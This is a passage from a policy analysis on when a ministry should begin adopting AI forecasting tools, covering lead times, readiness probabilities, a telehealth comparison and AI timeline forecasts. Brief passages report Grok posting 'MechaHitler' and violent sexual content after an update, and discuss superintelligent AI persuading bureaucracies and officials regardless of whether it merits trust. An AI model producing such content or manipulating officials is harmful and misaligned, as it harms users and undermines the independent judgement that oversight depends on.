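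A second AI could save the ministry the most time by helping it learn where the forecaster fails. It could check each forecast for misread questions and outdated sources. In the earlier example of an error that occurs in 2% of uses, a ministry whose staff notice one in five occurrences needs 1.4 years to be fairly sure of catching it. If the checker helps staff notice four in five, the ministry needs only 186 uses, or a little over four months. The checker would need different weaknesses from the forecaster, though, because two systems running on the same model may misread a question in the same way.

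Incentives to use a model depend more on the workplace than on the model. Bick and colleagues found that a firm's climate and policies play an important role in whether its employees use generative AI. A better model wouldn't change whether analysts get credit for citing its forecasts.

### New functions without a new purchase

A ministry may already have a chatbot that it bought for drafting letters, and the developer can add forecasting, claim checking or a longer research process to it. Staff could then use the new function without another contract, a new password or training on an unfamiliar program.

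The best evidence that a developer can remove an adoption lag for individuals almost immediately comes from ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to the guide. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switch that automatically decides when to use such a model, and their use rose dramatically. Users did not have to learn what the models were for or remember to select them.

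The same convenience can let a ministry skip useful checks. Staff can start using the new function before anyone has listed the planned questions, named an owner or recorded the analysts' own forecasts. Staff who trust the chatbot to draft letters may also trust its forecasts, although a good record at drafting is hardly evidence of skill at forecasting. The ministry could turn off new functions until it has tested them, if its contract allows this.

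Updates can also damage a tool that people already rely on. AI Futures Project reports that after an update in July 2025, X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent sexual fantasies. X briefly took it down. When it returned, millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

Forethought expects adoption to matter more as AI takes over the development of epistemic tools. It says the main constraint around 2024 was the quality of language models. By 2026, many useful tools could work with existing models, and the larger constraint was whether anyone invested in building them. If AI can take over design, programming and testing, that constraint will also ease, and three others will become more important.

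The first is computing power, which developers would need to run AI researchers and experiments, and perhaps to train specialized models. The best tools might then come from whoever has the most money. Adoption and trust would be another constraint, since even an excellent tool is useless if the wrong people use it or nobody does. Developers would also need ground truth, a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right. Coding agents improved quickly partly because a developer can run their code and see whether it works. Forecasters can likewise learn from outcomes, but a system that clarifies concepts has no such test. Developers can ask people to judge its answers, but human judgement becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the other work.

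These constraints may well become more important, but that alone doesn't show that adoption will be slow. Suppose a tool takes 12 months to build and another 24 to bring into reliable use. If AI cuts the building time to one month, the total falls from 36 months to 25, and adoption's share of it rises from 67% to 96%. If AI also cuts adoption to two months, adoption still accounts for two thirds of the time, but the whole process takes only three months. Adoption could therefore be the main bottleneck even if every ministry could safely wait, because the case for deploying early depends on how many months adoption takes, not on its share of the total.

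### AI agents and integration work

AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, might speed up adoption as well as development. An agent could connect a forecaster to the ministry's files, convert old reports into scored questions, and write instructions for staff. If it did this well, the ministry would need fewer of the technical specialists that governments struggle to hire.

In the private sector, integration still takes a lot of human work. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap*, a policy article from a Washington research organization, reports that integrated AI systems outside software development rarely work out of the box. In industry, they often need custom combinations of software, hardware and organizational changes. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that a company with access to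 the best models still found people useful for integration in 2025. An AI forecaster needs no new machinery, so it should be easier to integrate than AI in a factory.

Software engineering is a better test, because AI already does most of the coding. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan divides the work into deciding what to build, coding it and delivering it, each taking roughly a third of the time. Delivery includes checking the software, fitting it into the customer's systems and taking responsibility for the result. He says that AI has shortened the coding but that the other parts have expanded to fill the time saved. Even if they hadn't expanded, eliminating the coding would save only about a third of the time.

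The same arithmetic applies to a ministry. Suppose integration takes six months, three for software and documents and three for agreeing on who may see the forecasts and at what point in a decision to use them. If agents do the software and documents ten times faster, the total falls to 3.3 months. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the three months spent on agreements. Agents might also help reach the agreements by drafting several versions and finding conflicts between departments' rules. But they could also add work, because an agent with access to confidential files needs its own security review.

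Agents may also improve unevenly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results and its progress on open-ended tasks. An agent can immediately test whether a forecaster opens the right file, but it can't tell as quickly whether people at a meeting give the forecasts the right weight.

AI Futures Project thinks future systems could overcome many such limits by learning from much less data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so self-driving cars may have needed decades because they learn inefficiently, not because driving can't be learned faster. Similarly, an agent might learn a ministry's unwritten habits from a handful of meetings. But the ministry's staff would still have to learn about the agent, and they would learn no faster than before.

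AI Futures Project also suggests that AI companies could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This might speed up a purchase, but it would be a poor way to build appropriate reliance. An official needs evidence of a system's accuracy that does not depend on how well the system argues for itself, because a more persuasive AI is better able to win her agreement whether or not it deserves her trust.

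### Telehealth in 2020

American telehealth shows how quickly a profession can change its habits under pressure. Under Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, video and telephone visits rose from 0.1% of primary care visits in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, according to the US health department's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020). The share fell as clinics reopened but stayed far above its old level. An estimate of the lead time based on the years of low use before the pandemic would have been badly wrong.

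The pandemic gave doctors and patients a strong reason to avoid meeting in person, and the government changed the rules within weeks. Medicare had generally paid for telehealth only when the patient lived in a rural area and travelled to an approved site. In March it began paying for visits from home across the country. The health department said it would not penalize doctors who in good faith used everyday video apps that didn't meet its normal privacy requirements. Authorization and incentives can therefore change quickly when a government wants them to.

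However, much of what telehealth needed was already in place, so nobody had to invent a product or train a new profession in two months. Most patients had a telephone, and many had a computer or smartphone with a camera. Video software worked, insurers had ways to pay for remote visits, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had run a large telehealth program for years.

Doctors also kept using their own medical judgement. They could not physically examine a patient over a call, but they knew which symptoms were worrying and could ask the patient to come in if necessary. Many already knew the patient. A ministry that bought its first AI forecaster during a crisis could change its purchasing rules as quickly as Medicare changed its payment rules. But its officials would be relying on a new source of judgement, without comparable experience to help them decide when to overrule it.

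## When to start

How early a ministry should start depends on how long the whole process takes and on when the decision will come, which nobody knows.

### Adding up the lead time

The lead time is the sum of the steps that must happen in sequence, counting only the longest of any that run at the same time. If the ministry starts a two-month security review and a six-month contract process together, then spends 24 months moving the tool from shadow use to a standing role, the lead time is 6 + 24, or 30 months. Arranging access to internal files might take four months, but this adds nothing to the total if the ministry does it while the tool answers questions from public information.

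A faster security review would save no time here, because the ministry would still be waiting for the contract. Ordering through an existing contract in one month would save four months, and the security review would then take longer than the ordering.

Parallel steps also tend to take longer together than each does on average. If the ministry needs two approvals, and each is equally likely to take three months or nine, each takes six on average. But both finish in three months only a quarter of the time, so the ministry waits 7.5 months on average.

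### The chance of being ready

Let S be the date when the ministry starts, L the lead time and N the need date. The ministry is ready if N falls after S + L, so its chance of being ready is

R = P(N > S + L)

The following need dates are invented to show how the formula works. The need date has a 25% chance of falling by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 75% by the end of 2034. The probability is spread evenly within each interval, and the first interval starts at the end of 2026.

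With a 30-month lead time, a ministry that starts at the end of 2026 is ready in mid-2029. There is a 43.75% chance that the need date will have passed by then, so the ministry has about a 56% chance of being ready in time. Starting a year later lowers that chance to 47.5%.

| Lead time | Start at end of 2026 | Start at end of 2027 | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 87.5% | 68.8% | 18.8 points |
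| 15 months | 71.9% | 59.4% | 12.5 points |
| 30 months | 56.3% | 47.5% | 8.8 points |
| 48 months | 45.0% | 40.0% | 5.0 points |

In this example, a shorter lead time makes the ministry more likely to be ready in time, but it does not make delay less harmful. Starting a year later means being ready a year later, which lowers the ministry's chance of being ready in time by the probability that the need date falls within that year. The need date is more likely to fall in any one of the next few years than in any one year of the 2030s, so a year's delay lowers that chance more for a ministry that could have been ready soon.

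The pattern is different when the deadline is known. If the decision will certainly come in January 2030, a ministry that needs 15 months of lead time loses nothing by waiting until October 2028, while one that needs 30 months has to start by July 2027.

The table also assumes that the ministry fixes its starting date in advance. It could instead wait for signs that a decision is coming, which works if the warning is longer than the lead time. A ministry that needs three months to prepare loses nothing by waiting if it gets six months' warning, but one that needs 30 months would have to see the decision coming at least that far ahead. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, that part of the lead time can't be shortened later.

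Only the sum of S and L matters, so shortening the lead time by a month, for example by checking the tool's answers better, helps as much as starting a month earlier.

### Adding the risk of a failed launch

An early launch may be more likely to fail, for example because the tool makes a public mistake and the ministry bans it. If waiting until the end of 2027 cuts that risk to 10%, the chance of a successful launch that is ready in time is 0.475 × 0.9, or about 43%. Starting at once, with a failure risk of f, gives 0.5625 × (1 − f), which is higher only if f is below 24%.

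This treats a failed launch as final, although the ministry might get a second attempt. Suppose a failure comes a year after the start and leads to a three-year ban, after which the ministry tries again with a 10% risk of failure. If the ministry gets this second chance whether it starts early or late, starting at once is better as long as its initial risk is below about 41%. The length of a ban therefore matters about as much as the risk of failure, and there is little evidence on either.

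The model also counts a partly ready ministry as unready. If the need date comes halfway through the lead time, the staff may already have a list of the tool's errors and some scored forecasts. If readiness grows steadily from nothing at the start of the lead time to full value at the end, the ministry's expected readiness is about 74% if it starts now and 60% if it waits, so the delay lowers it by about 15 points instead of nine. This assumption could overstate the value of partial readiness, because officials who trust a tool before they know its weaknesses might be worse off than those who have never used it.

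The model also doesn't allow for differences in the tool's quality. If the failure risks were equal, waiting would break even when it made the tool about 18% more useful at the need date. But a ministry that starts early can install the latest version too, so waiting gets it a better tool only if starting early would lock it into an old product.

### What current forecasts are about

AI forecasts roughly indicate when the need date might fall, but they differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project has some of the earliest dates. In November 2026, three of its forecasters and their colleagues predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers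 working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their forecast for the AI researcher assumes no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development.

These dates changed a lot within a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, according to AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The invented need dates above are slightly later than Halstead's.

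The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in even the most aggressive of their models.

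Outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He took the report seriously but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that OpenAI's and Google's internal data show AI completing much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

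Metaculus's forecasters gave a later date, but for a different event. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked them about a single system that could pass several tests. One test, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is a two-hour conversation with judges who try to tell whether they are talking to a machine. In October 2025 the forecasters' central date was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 shows September 2032, and by July the date was October 2032. These forecasts all predate METR's report.

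The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters gave a much later date. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, in a survey that ended in May 2026. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with an investor's annual report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, which will make the prediction hard to score.

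Past errors are a reason to give the later dates less weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is too short a test to show whether the same people are wrong about 2050.

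None of these forecasts predicts the need date. A government may have to decide about an AI system before anyone builds it. Lifland and colleagues, for example, want an industry-wide pause before a superhuman researcher arrives, so advice about whether to pause would have to come before the date they forecast. Decisions about how to treat digital minds might come years after that date. thezvi separates the time until AI has some capability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A need date could fall before the first of these or between any two, but advice is useless after the last.

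Government decisions can also change when AI milestones arrive. If governments agreed to slow AI development, a milestone forecast for 2027 might come in the 2030s, and governments would then have to decide new questions, such as when to end the agreement.

The next table shows how much the assumed need dates matter. The "earlier" row assumes a 60% chance that the need arrives by the end of 2027, 80% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2030. The "later" row is loosely based on the spread of dates on Metaculus and assumes a 25% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 75% by the end of 2045.

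| Need dates | 30 months, start end of 2026 | 30 months, start end of 2027 | 15 months, start end of 2026 | 15 months, start end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 17.5% | 12.5% | 35.0% | 18.8% |
| Original example | 56.3% | 47.5% | 71.9% | 59.4% |
| Later | 71.9% | 65.6% | 84.4% | 73.4% |

If the earlier dates are right, a ministry with a 30-month lead time will probably be too late even if it starts now. It would do better to shorten the process and plan to face the decision only partly ready. If the need date almost certainly falls after 2040, a year's delay would do almost no harm. thezvi warns against relying on either possibility, since a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback for when the important events come later.

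### The case for waiting

AI forecasters are improving so quickly that a specialized product bought today may soon have little advantage over a general model. The best systems come from startups, which use methods such as having models from several companies debate a question. Mantic also gives its system paywalled data, according to Hindustan Times. But Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized ones and would match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. A ministry that spends six months buying a specialized forecaster could find that its ordinary chatbot has become just as good.

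Prices have fallen too. According to the same blogger, hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. AI agents may also make integration cheaper.

Forethought generally favours early work on these tools but accepts part of this case. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, it says that when it is realistic to "just wait and have it done cheaply later", people can spend their time on something else. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that new AI systems may make early work useless or unnecessary, as deep learning did to older translation software. Companies may build the same thing anyway.

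Forethought replies that temporary work can still be worthwhile if it helps at a critical time or leads to further improvements. A scaffold useful for only eight months would be worth building if a major decision fell within those months. Forethought also recommends choosing work that companies have little reason to fund, or that will be slow to automate because it needs people. Helping a ministry's staff learn to use forecasts meets both criteria.

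The most serious drawback of starting early may be the staff time it takes. If five analysts each spend four hours a week writing questions, making their own forecasts and checking the tool's, that adds up to 20 hours a week, about half of a full-time job. A small office might have to drop another project, and the person who understands AI best is probably the one everyone else needs. If the decision turns out to be ten years away, the office could have used most of those hours better.

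These are good reasons to avoid a large purchase and a long contract, but weaker reasons to put off everything, because much of what a ministry needs by 2030 is not part of the product it would buy in 2027.

### Rushed adoption in a crisis

Vaintrob argues that governments that put off preparing for AI may end up adopting it in a hurry. Pressure to use AI will probably keep growing, and agencies may rush to adopt it after a visible failure or a change in political priorities. They would then have less time to test systems, secure them or develop their own, whereas agencies that adopt gradually can train experts and improve their safeguards. She also expects that by the time they do rush, fewer companies will control the best AI, which would weaken the government's bargaining position, and that more capable systems will do more damage when they fail.

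In the readiness model, an unprepared ministry goes without the tool. If Vaintrob is right, it may use the tool badly instead. If being unready does, on average, a quarter as much harm as being ready does good, every percentage point of readiness is worth a quarter more, including those lost to delay. But if the ministry would otherwise rely on one official's guess, even a hastily adopted forecasting tool might improve the decision, and delay would then do less harm than the model suggests.

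A demand for rapid change can arrive with little notice. In late 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight technology companies, responding to recent advances in breaking encryption, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. An organization that already has a list of where it uses the older encryption can start replacing it, while others have to make that list first, when everyone is looking for the same specialists.

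Vaintrob also proposes preparations outside government. Teams of AI experts could stand by to join agencies at short notice. Other groups could build monitoring tools and keep testing the latest AI products, so that officials who have to choose quickly know which ones work.

An agency would still have to adopt whatever outsiders had prepared. It would need several levels of approval, a contract and trained staff, and in a crisis this might take as long as building something itself. This is a serious problem for a finished but unfamiliar tool. It is less of a problem for test results, which officials can read without installing anything, or for experts who already have security clearance and an agreement with the agency. Outside preparation therefore works best when someone inside the agency has already arranged how to use it.

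Vaintrob acknowledges that early adoption has its own dangers. Officials who get used to AI may stop noticing the risks or want to automate more than the government can handle safely. She still expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than would be safest overall. She also argues for keeping safety rules light, because agencies will drop rules that are too burdensome to follow, especially in a crisis. A ministry could therefore choose two or three checks that its staff can still carry out on the busiest day of the year.

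### Early work that outlasts a model

Starting early is worth little if each new model makes the previous year's work useless. Forethought expects good datasets to last longer than scaffolding built around one model, because they depend less on how a particular system works. Likewise, a ministry's preparations will last longer if they depend less on a particular system.

| Early work | Does it last through a change of model? |
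|---|---|
| An owner with time and authority | Yes, because someone has to manage whichever product the ministry uses |
| Scoring rules and a store of questions and outcomes | Yes, although a new model may have seen the answers to old questions |
| Analysts' own scored forecasts | Yes, if analysts keep adding to them |
| Access to data | Mostly, though a new vendor may need new permissions |
| Staff who can write clear questions and check answers | Mostly, though they have to learn each version's errors |
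| A list of the tool's known errors | Partly, as a set of things to test in the next version |
| Instructions and scaffolding tuned to one model | Often not |
| A long, exclusive licence | No, and it could delay the switch to something better |

Even the lasting items need upkeep. If a fifth of the analysts leave each year, only about half of those trained in January 2027 will still be there in January 2030. Because of this turnover, the owner needs a deputy, and the office has to write down why it scores questions the way it does.

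The ministry can do most of this work without relying on an AI. During 2027, it can appoint an owner, settle who controls its data and have analysts score their own forecasts, then deploy a tool at the end of the year. If this preparation takes 12 months off the 30-month lead time, the ministry would be ready in mid-2029, the same as if it had deployed at the end of 2026. If waiting also cuts the risk of a failed launch to 10%, its chance of success is 0.5625 × 0.9, or about 51%, compared with 43% if it had spent the year doing nothing. Deploying at the end of 2026 would be better only if the risk of a failed launch then were below 10%.

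If preparation saves only six months, the chance of success is 45%, and deploying at once is better as long as its risk is below 20%. Preparation is unlikely to save the whole lead time, because staff can't learn how they behave with a tool until they use one. A ministry could start that learning during 2027 too, by using a tool for a few low-stakes questions under a contract it can end within months.
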